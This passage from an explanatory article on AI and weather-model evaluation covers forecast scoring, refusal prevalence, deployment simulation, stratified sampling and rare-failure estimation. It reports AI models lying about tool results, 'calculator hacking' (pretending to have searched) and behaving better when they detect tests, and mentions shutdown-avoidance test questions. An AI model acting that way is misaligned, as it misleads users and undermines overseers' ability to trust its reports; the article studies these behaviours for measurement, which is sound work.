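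In October, Zhang joined some of the same researchers for a direct comparison of metrics. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, used forecasts for 2022 from HRES and operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora. They judged all four against ECMWF's analysis and took their records from 1979–2017. Their miss and false-alarm rates, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, imply these counts for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

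| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught far more records but also raised far more false alarms. Based on these counts, HRES is a better basis for a heat warning than any of the AI models if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, Aurora is better than HRES.

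The metrics gave different rankings because they treat these errors differently. When the researchers scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally won. On a threshold-weighted version of squared error, which counts false alarms, HRES did worst at longer lead times. HRES also did not win consistently on the June study's measure of potential skill.

The threshold-weighted squared error has its own bias. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C receives a penalty of 1 point, but a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C receives 3. This happens because the score is designed to reward forecasts of the average outcome, and the researchers warn against treating the ratio as a measure of the relative harm of the two errors. A public health agency would probably want the larger penalty to fall on the missed record.

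Changing the dataset that forecasts are judged against can also reverse the result. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of the same heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when judged against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset. The original finding is therefore more robust for wind than for temperature.

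### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the April study, told Carbon Brief that the three AI models in the study belonged to an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of dozens of possible forecasts. If 12 of 60 forecasts exceed the existing record, the forecast chance of a new record is 20%, even if the average forecast is well below the existing one.

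*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two probabilistic AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It scores forecasts of heat over land in 2022 against ECMWF's analysis, and counts a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour. For three-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2's Brier score on records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. WeatherNext 2's advantage on the threshold-weighted CRPS showed no sign of shrinking as the heat became more extreme, staying between 22% and 24% from moderately hot days up to records.

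Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A model could lower this share by forecasting records too often, but WeatherNext 2 forecast them about as often as they occurred. After a statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed a similar share (9–16%), but it forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. A tester who looked only at the records that occurred would have rated WeatherNext 2 and the corrected ensemble about equally.

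These results also depend on the reference truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score on records for three-day forecasts. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. This is the most convincing evidence for the AI models because neither had trained directly on the station data, although both ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis incorporate those measurements.

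Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They used ERA5 as the truth and to define records relative to 1979–2021. For two-day forecasts, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the advantage fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For two-day wind forecasts, three of the models were 16–19% better, but the small model GenCast-mini was 29% worse. When ECMWF's analysis was used as the truth instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, though they did better at more extreme thresholds.

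About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on two-day heat forecasts came from cases where no record occurred. It assigned less probability to records that never happened, while its penalty on those that did happen hardly changed. Fewer false alarms are useful because people are more likely to act on warnings they trust. But a city that wants to miss fewer heatwaves would gain little from this improvement. The heat results at the most extreme thresholds are based on only 28 observed cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

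### Better models or better scoring?

The verdict on GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi changed even though the models stayed the same. Researchers often train such models to minimize squared error, which encourages them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, the forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 39 °C, which is below a record of 40 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average can have errors that grow with the size of the record, so this pattern doesn't prove that a model has a cap on the values it can forecast.

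Wessel and colleagues found that HRES also had a much smaller error on heat records than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble, so its advantage isn't simply that it uses physics rather than AI. They argue that averaging smooths out extremes and a single run doesn't. Smoothing explains why averages cross the record less often, but not why their errors are larger. If HRES were a random pick from the possible outcomes, it would on average fall as far short of the records that occurred as the ensemble average does, and its extra scatter would make its error larger. HRES must have some other advantage on those days, such as a tendency to forecast too much heat, its finer resolution, or a reference truth that comes from the same model. The April study also found the widest gap at short lead times, when weather is most predictable and the forecaster's dilemma should matter least. The scoring critique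 therefore probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

Unlike the older models, the newer ones give users probabilities directly, so users don't have to correct a single number. It is less clear how much more information they provide about extremes, because the October studies changed the year and the physics-based model used for comparison as well as the AI models. In the June study, GraphCast's converted forecasts tended to score slightly better than those of GenCast, a probabilistic AI model, although the conversion benefited from hindsight. Much of the useful information may therefore already have been in the older forecasts, but anyone who took them at face value would still have missed most heat records.

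### Applying this to other AI systems

Testers of other AI systems should score false alarms together with misses, for the same reason that they should penalize unnecessary refusals. They should also choose severe cases by what is known before the outcome. A fair test of a triage system could include everyone who reports chest pain, but not only those who turn out to be having a heart attack. Even when testers define severity in advance, they should keep the cases that turn out to be mild. Zhang and colleagues fixed their record thresholds in advance, but their main metric covered only the cases that passed them. Testers can also safely group cases by the system's own forecast, for example by checking whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of an emergency had one.

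Weather services can count misses and false alarms because they can compare every forecast with an estimate of what happened, including on uneventful days. Few other fields have the data to do this. A hospital may never learn what happened to a patient whom a chatbot told to stay at home, and a company can't observe what a blocked request would have led to.

Unlike a weather forecast, medical advice can also change the outcome for the patient. If early treatment prevents the emergency that a system predicted, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Temperature has a natural scale for a threshold-weighted score, but harm usually doesn't, so testers may have to settle for defining severe outcomes as yes or no and using the Brier score.

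Even for weather, two standard data sources differ on which records were set, and the choice of source can change which model scores best. Medical labels are probably at least as uncertain, so testers should check whether their ranking of models stays the same with a second, independent set of labels.

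## Modelling the cases a system will meet in use

Most AI test sets have a different mix of cases from real use. To predict how a system will perform in use, testers therefore need to estimate how often each condition occurs, measure how often the system fails in it, and combine the two. Weather services can avoid this because they can test a forecast on every day of the year, so their tests contain each kind of weather as often as it occurs.

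*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose 1,000 pictures include 900 cats will report an accuracy of 94%, while one whose pictures include 900 dogs will report 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs by how common each animal is.

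The same weighting gives any system's failure rate in use, and including severity turns it into expected harm.

### Adjusting refusal rates for prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose a version of this calculation for tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category, such as requests about self-harm. The formula estimates how often a query is a harmful request that the model doesn't refuse. Yu and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The last column below shows the results recalculated from those inputs.

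| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

For violence and sexual content, these results differ from those Yu and colleagues printed, about 11,500 and 1,200 per million respectively. Their figures follow only if the two prevalences are swapped, so they either listed the prevalences in the wrong rows or used the wrong ones in the calculation. With the prevalences as listed, unrefused requests for sexual content are about six times as common as those for violence, rather than about a tenth as common. The error doesn't affect their general argument, because exposure still differs about 800-fold between self-harm and sexual content, even though the model refuses over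 80% of requests in every category.

The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as benchmark requests. This may be wrong, since real requests can be milder than test prompts, or better disguised. The formula also leaves out severity. Self-harm and sexual content would contribute equally to expected harm only if an unrefused request about self-harm did about 800 times as much harm as an unrefused request for sexual content.

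### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Developers with access to their own traffic can measure failures on real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation.

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. For each message, they delete everything after it and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the team's list, and the share of replies that show a given kind is the predicted rate for that kind. After release, the team grades the new model's real conversations in the same way to check the predictions.

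The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly deceptive behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When the team had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each conventional evaluation.

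The team compared how well the simulation and "Challenging Prompts", a test that OpenAI builds around cases its existing models handled badly, predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. For changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

The gap is encouraging, but it is based on only 13 cases, nine of them from retrospective analyses of earlier models. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't show a change. When the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14, so neither did much better than chance.

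Predicting the actual rate of misbehaviour is harder. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its predictions after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. It then compared them with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation's predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse on the proper scoring rule the team had chosen in advance.

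The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 207. A developer who relied on GPT-5.2's rate of 65 would have underestimated the new rate by about a factor of three.

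The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had therefore predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

To find the cause of the prediction errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for the method, because making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting what users will ask. But until the simulation is more realistic, a low predicted rate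 is weak evidence that a behaviour is rare.

Realism is hardest to achieve for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. In one version, this model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the model lacked these resources. The judge was itself a language model, and sessions that look real on average could still be unrealistic in the rare cases where an agent does serious damage.

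Outside testers can't usually see a company's traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least for ChatGPT. In December, OpenAI still listed deployment simulation among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

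### Why a representative sample contains few severe cases

A random sample contains each condition about as often as it occurs in use. It is good for estimating how often common failures happen, but severe conditions are often rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular kind of crisis, a sample of 700,000 will contain about seven. A model that mishandles 30% of them will fail about twice, and two failures are too few to estimate the rate well.

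Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and set the threshold so that the chance of missing any kind at least that common was at most 5%. The threshold is 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average and would almost always appear at least ten times.

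In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 2,800 times a day. The study found only one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common when it first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, but that is little evidence of whether it would detect something rarer or better hidden. For known behaviours, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

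The main study's sample also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It had no traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they may also remove high-stakes cases. For example, people may prefer a Temporary Chat for a sensitive problem, and a company that uses the API may give the model control over payments or records. If failures are more common or more severe in such cases, even perfect predictions for the sampled traffic will understate the harm across all use.

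To estimate expected harm from the predicted rates, testers would also have to grade the severity of each failure, because "non-violent wrongdoing" could include both advice on avoiding a bus fare and help with a large fraud.

### Testing severe conditions more often than they occur

Testers can learn more about severe conditions by testing them more often than they occur in use. In this method, called *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the cases into conditions, decides how many to test in each, and then corrects for the uneven testing by weighting each condition's result by its real share of use. Williams and colleagues suggest it as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

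This can help a lot with the invented system that fails on 1% of routine cases, 5% of demanding cases and 30% of crises. Crises make up only 1% of cases but account for almost all of the system's expected harm of 3.05 units per case. A simple random sample of 1,000 cases will contain about three crisis failures on average, and each adds one unit to the estimate. About one sample in twenty will contain none, and the estimate will be around 0.05.

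To find the best number of tests for each condition, let *W*ᵢ be condition *i*'s share of use, *S*ᵢ the severity of a failure in it, *p*ᵢ its failure rate, and *n*ᵢ the number of tests. Each test has two possible results, pass or fail, so the standard deviation of a single result is σᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)). If the shares and severities are known, the variance of the estimated expected harm is

variance = Σ (*W*ᵢ*S*ᵢσᵢ)² ÷ *n*ᵢ

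One more test in condition *i* lowers the variance by about (*W*ᵢ*S*ᵢσᵢ)² ÷ *n*ᵢ². If this reduction is larger in one condition than in another, the tester can improve the estimate by moving a test to the condition where it helps more. No such move helps once the reductions are equal everywhere, which happens when

*n*ᵢ is proportional to *W*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ × σᵢ

The number of tests for each group of cases should be proportional to its share (*W*ᵢ) times its severity (*S*ᵢ) times its standard deviation (σᵢ). With *N* tests in total, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is Σ *W*ᵢ*S*ᵢσᵢ ÷ √*N*. Without the severity term, this rule is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that Neyman allocation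 minimizes the variance.

| Condition | Share | Severity | Standard deviation | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Demanding | 0.09 | 10 | 0.218 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.458 | 4.58 | 94% |

About 94% of the tests should therefore go to the 1% of cases that are crises. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is 4.87 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.15. If the tester instead samples cases in the same proportions as real use, only ten are crises and the standard error is 1.45, almost half the quantity being estimated. The tester would need about 89,000 tests in those proportions to match the precision of the better design.

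The raw failure rate on such a test set looks very bad, at 28.4%. The system would typically fail 282 of the 941 crisis tests, 2 of the 40 demanding ones and none of the 19 routine ones. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of use and its severity gives an expected harm of 3.04, very close to the true value. Testers who publish results from a stratified test should therefore always publish the weights too.

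The best design for estimating expected harm is a poor one for estimating accuracy, because it includes few tests of routine cases. The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 tests.

| Design | Routine / demanding / crisis tests | Standard error of expected harm (true value 3.05) | Standard error of failure rate (true value 1.65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as use | 900 / 90 / 10 | 1.45 | 0.39 points |
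| Best for failure rate | 787 / 173 / 40 | 0.72 | 0.36 points |
| Equal numbers | 333 / 333 / 334 | 0.25 | 0.50 points |
| Best for expected harm | 19 / 40 / 941 | 0.15 | 2.08 points |

Equal numbers are a good compromise here. They give most of the improvement in the harm estimate and reduce the precision of the failure rate only slightly, and the tester doesn't have to guess anything in advance.

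*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows why weighting has such a large effect. Developers of systems that predict rare events often weight each rare case by the number of common cases per rare one. With that weight, the best design has equal numbers of rare and common cases, rather than numbers proportional to how often each occurs. In the invented example, a crisis failure is 1,000 times as bad as a routine one, but routine cases are only 90 times as common as crises, so crises get far more than an equal share.

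The benefit is much smaller when every error counts the same. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model estimated where a larger one's results would vary most on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge benchmark. Compared with random sampling, an approximate version of Neyman's rule reduced the mean squared error by about 16%, and proportional allocation by about 9%. In the invented example, the best design reduces it by about 99% because one rare condition accounts for most of the harm.

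### What the tester has to know in advance

The allocation rule uses the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, but rough guesses are often enough. Suppose a tester guesses that the system fails in 5% of crises, when it actually fails in 30%. Following the rule, the tester then assigns about 88% of the tests to crises instead of 94%, and the standard error rises only from 0.154 to 0.156.

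A guess of zero is much worse, because the rule then assigns no tests to that condition. This can easily happen if the tester bases the guess on a small pilot. A system that fails in 5% of crises will pass all ten tests in a pilot about 60% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a fix for a design that begins with ten tests per group. It adds half a success and half a failure to each group's results, so a group with ten passes out of ten has an estimated failure rate of about 4.5% and still gets some of the remaining tests.

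Testers can also update the allocation after every result. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes one way to do this, and recommends setting a minimum number of tests for each group and reporting how many each group received. It also warns that very small pilots and heavy-tailed results can distort early allocations. Both problems are likely when a few failures cause most of the harm.

Even a perfect allocation leaves errors that the standard error doesn't include. If the tester assumes crises make up 1% of use but they make up 2%, the expected harm is about twice the estimate, however many crises the tester examined. Measuring a condition's share can take little work, because nobody has to grade the system's answers. If a tester could reliably sort 100,000 logged conversations by condition, the estimated share of crises would typically be within about 3% of its true value.

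Sorting cases reliably is harder. Suppose one in every 1,000 cases labelled routine is a crisis that nobody recognized. At the usual 30% failure rate, these cases would raise expected harm by 0.27 units, or about 9%. The design with only 19 routine tests would almost certainly miss them. The problem would be worse if crises that are hard for a classifier to recognize are also hard for the system to handle, which seems likely when someone mentions a serious symptom in passing. This is another reason to keep testing many cases that appear routine.

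### Conditions with several features

Cars and trains meet conditions that combine several features, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road. Knowing how often each feature occurs isn't enough to work out how often they occur together. Suppose 4% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk. If the two were independent, foggy twilight would make up 0.4% of driving. But if half of the driving in fog takes place at dawn or dusk, foggy twilight makes up 2%. A tester who assumed independence would underestimate the harm from foggy twilight by a factor of five.

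Writing down a probability for every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Wiesbrock instead proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON. An ontology here is a structured list of the things a system may encounter and their properties. For a self-driving train, it could include weather, curves in the track, signals and road crossings. The list describes the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system has to work.

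The engineer first uses sources like weather records to estimate how often each property takes each value, considered separately from the other properties, such as how often it snows. The engineer then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as no snow when it is warm or hot. Others are tendencies, such as temperatures peaking around midday or fog being more common in the morning and evening. An algorithm then tries to assign probabilities to combinations of values so that they keep the individual frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as possible. The engineer can loosen a dependency by adding noise, for example so that fog remains possible at noon.

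The result is a *Bayesian network*, a model in which the probability of each property depends on the properties it is linked to. Testers can use it to generate test cases. They can also use it to reweight existing results, as long as they have tested every combination that occurs with more than negligible probability. If the engineer changes a frequency, the algorithm recalculates the combinations.

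Wiesbrock suggests dividing conditions until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but admits this can hardly be done systematically. For estimates of harm, severity should also be about the same within each condition. Otherwise, averaging over a condition can obscure the cases that are both more difficult and more severe.

The same problem arises when a condition includes different groups of people. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to fail to detect one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the train roughly meets the requirement on average, although it misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock therefore recommends testing the requirement separately for each group.

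Researchers have tried PEONs only in an exploratory railway project, and Wiesbrock has not yet compared them with conventional testing on a concrete system. Generating cases as often as they occur in real use produces few severe ones, so a PEON may be most useful as a source of weights for a stratified test.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, concentrate on the failure rates. They treat each combination of features as a separate situation, count the system's successes and failures in it, and calculate how uncertain the resulting rate is. They tested this on a system that detects objects in driving images. Overall, it found 65.3% of the people in the images:

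| Situation | People in the images | Found by the system |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% |

The system found only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Finding all 22 would have raised the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the average is almost no guide to performance in these conditions. The true rate is very uncertain because the sample is small, and some of the 22 may have been in the same image. But if the detections were independent, even a generous estimate would put the true rate below 50%. Herd and colleagues say that a result like this could justify restricting use in such conditions or first collecting more data on them.

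Their method avoids extreme conclusions from very small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation. For example, the system missed the only truck in fog at night, so the method estimates a detection rate of one in three instead of zero and marks the estimate as highly uncertain. The method can also split a result between situations if it is unclear which one the system was in. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

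In its general form, CUBICS estimates how often a situation occurs by multiplying the probabilities of its individual features. This treats the features as independent, the same assumption that makes the estimate for foggy twilight too low in the example above. A PEON could supply better frequencies, though nobody appears to have combined the two methods.

CUBICS doesn't weight failures by severity either, so missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian counts as much as missing one directly ahead. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the number of situations grows very quickly. Ten features with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, many of which will have little or no data. Merging situations gives each group more data but risks hiding a dangerous combination inside a larger, safer group. Engineers should therefore be most reluctant to merge situations where a failure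 would be severe, even when examples are few.

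## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Some failures are so rare that even a test as large as OpenAI's deployment simulation will probably contain none. Testers therefore need to know which failure rates they can rule out when a test finds no failures, and how to estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

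(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 2,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%, or about one in 667. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound isn't necessarily a likely value for the true rate, which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

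A tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide the difference between these two levels, although a system at the lower level fails 100 times as often.

If neither of two systems fails in testing, the tests also can't show which one is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model that had to write code to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time. The model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs before security training or in 2,000 runs after it. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made mistakes rarer.

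The 3/*n* rule also requires independent tests. Suppose the 2,000 tests are sixteen variants of each of 125 cases, and the system handles every variant of a case the same way. The tester then has only 125 independent results, and the bound rises to 2.4%. A bound for one condition can use only the tests in that condition.

### One reply per question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one safe reply doesn't show that a model will always answer the same question safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. For each request, they generated one reply by taking the most likely word at every step, then 10,000 replies with the usual randomness. They used a language model to classify replies as harmful or not.

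| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these replies as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that its false alarms are rarer than that, at least on that model's replies. So most of the increase is probably real, and a test with one reply per request would have missed it. The ranking also changed with the number of replies, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 replies per request.

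### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a random reply to it shows a particular behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because a query with a probability of 1% is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, even if a single reply to each looks safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast how risky the riskiest queries will be in a deployment much larger than the test.

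They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, shows that the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

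log(share above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative. To fit the line, they take the ten highest scores in the test and plot them against the logarithm of the share of test queries that scored at least as high. They then extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among *n* queries. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

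The published version of this step has −*b* instead of +*b*, which looks like a sign error. Converting the score back into a probability gives the scaling relation

−log *p*ₙ = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

So −log *p*ₙ shrinks as a power of the number of queries, and *p*ₙ rises towards 1. Suppose that *a* is −5 and the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. The forecast for the riskiest query is then 0.3% among 10,000 queries, 2.6% among 100,000 and 9.9% among a million. If *a* were −4, the forecast for a million queries would be 19%, so a small error in a slope based on ten points can change the forecast a lot.

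Harm can also come from queries that each carry little risk. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply would be 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold.

For most of their tests, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating replies. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table shows each method's average logarithmic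 error converted into a factor.

| What they forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error of 47-fold is still large. About 72% of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average to produce an average error that large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

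The method did much better when the behaviour was defined less narrowly. In a smaller test, the researchers generated many replies to each query and checked them for a relevant keyword, and the typical error was about 1.5-fold. The error was also about 1.5-fold in multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, when no test query had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option.

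These tests covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation, and the deployment queries came from the same source as the test queries. Real deployments can contain kinds of queries that are missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 involves a severe condition. An evaluation of 1,000 queries will contain no such queries about 90% of the time, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the model is much more likely to fail on these queries, the ten highest test scores will reflect only the milder ones, and the forecast will be too low.

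*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that a missing kind of query causes this error. A tail that bends away from the straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. This is a serious concern for anyone relying on the method, because real prompts are probably more varied than queries one model wrote from a single set of instructions.

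Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simple simulated maze. It also reduced worst-case risk about as much as, or more than, training aimed directly at reducing it. But it can't help with a condition that is also missing from the training queries, unless the improvement carries over to that condition.

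### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Forecasts like these require an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed. The tester generates replies from an altered version of the model that produces the failure more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

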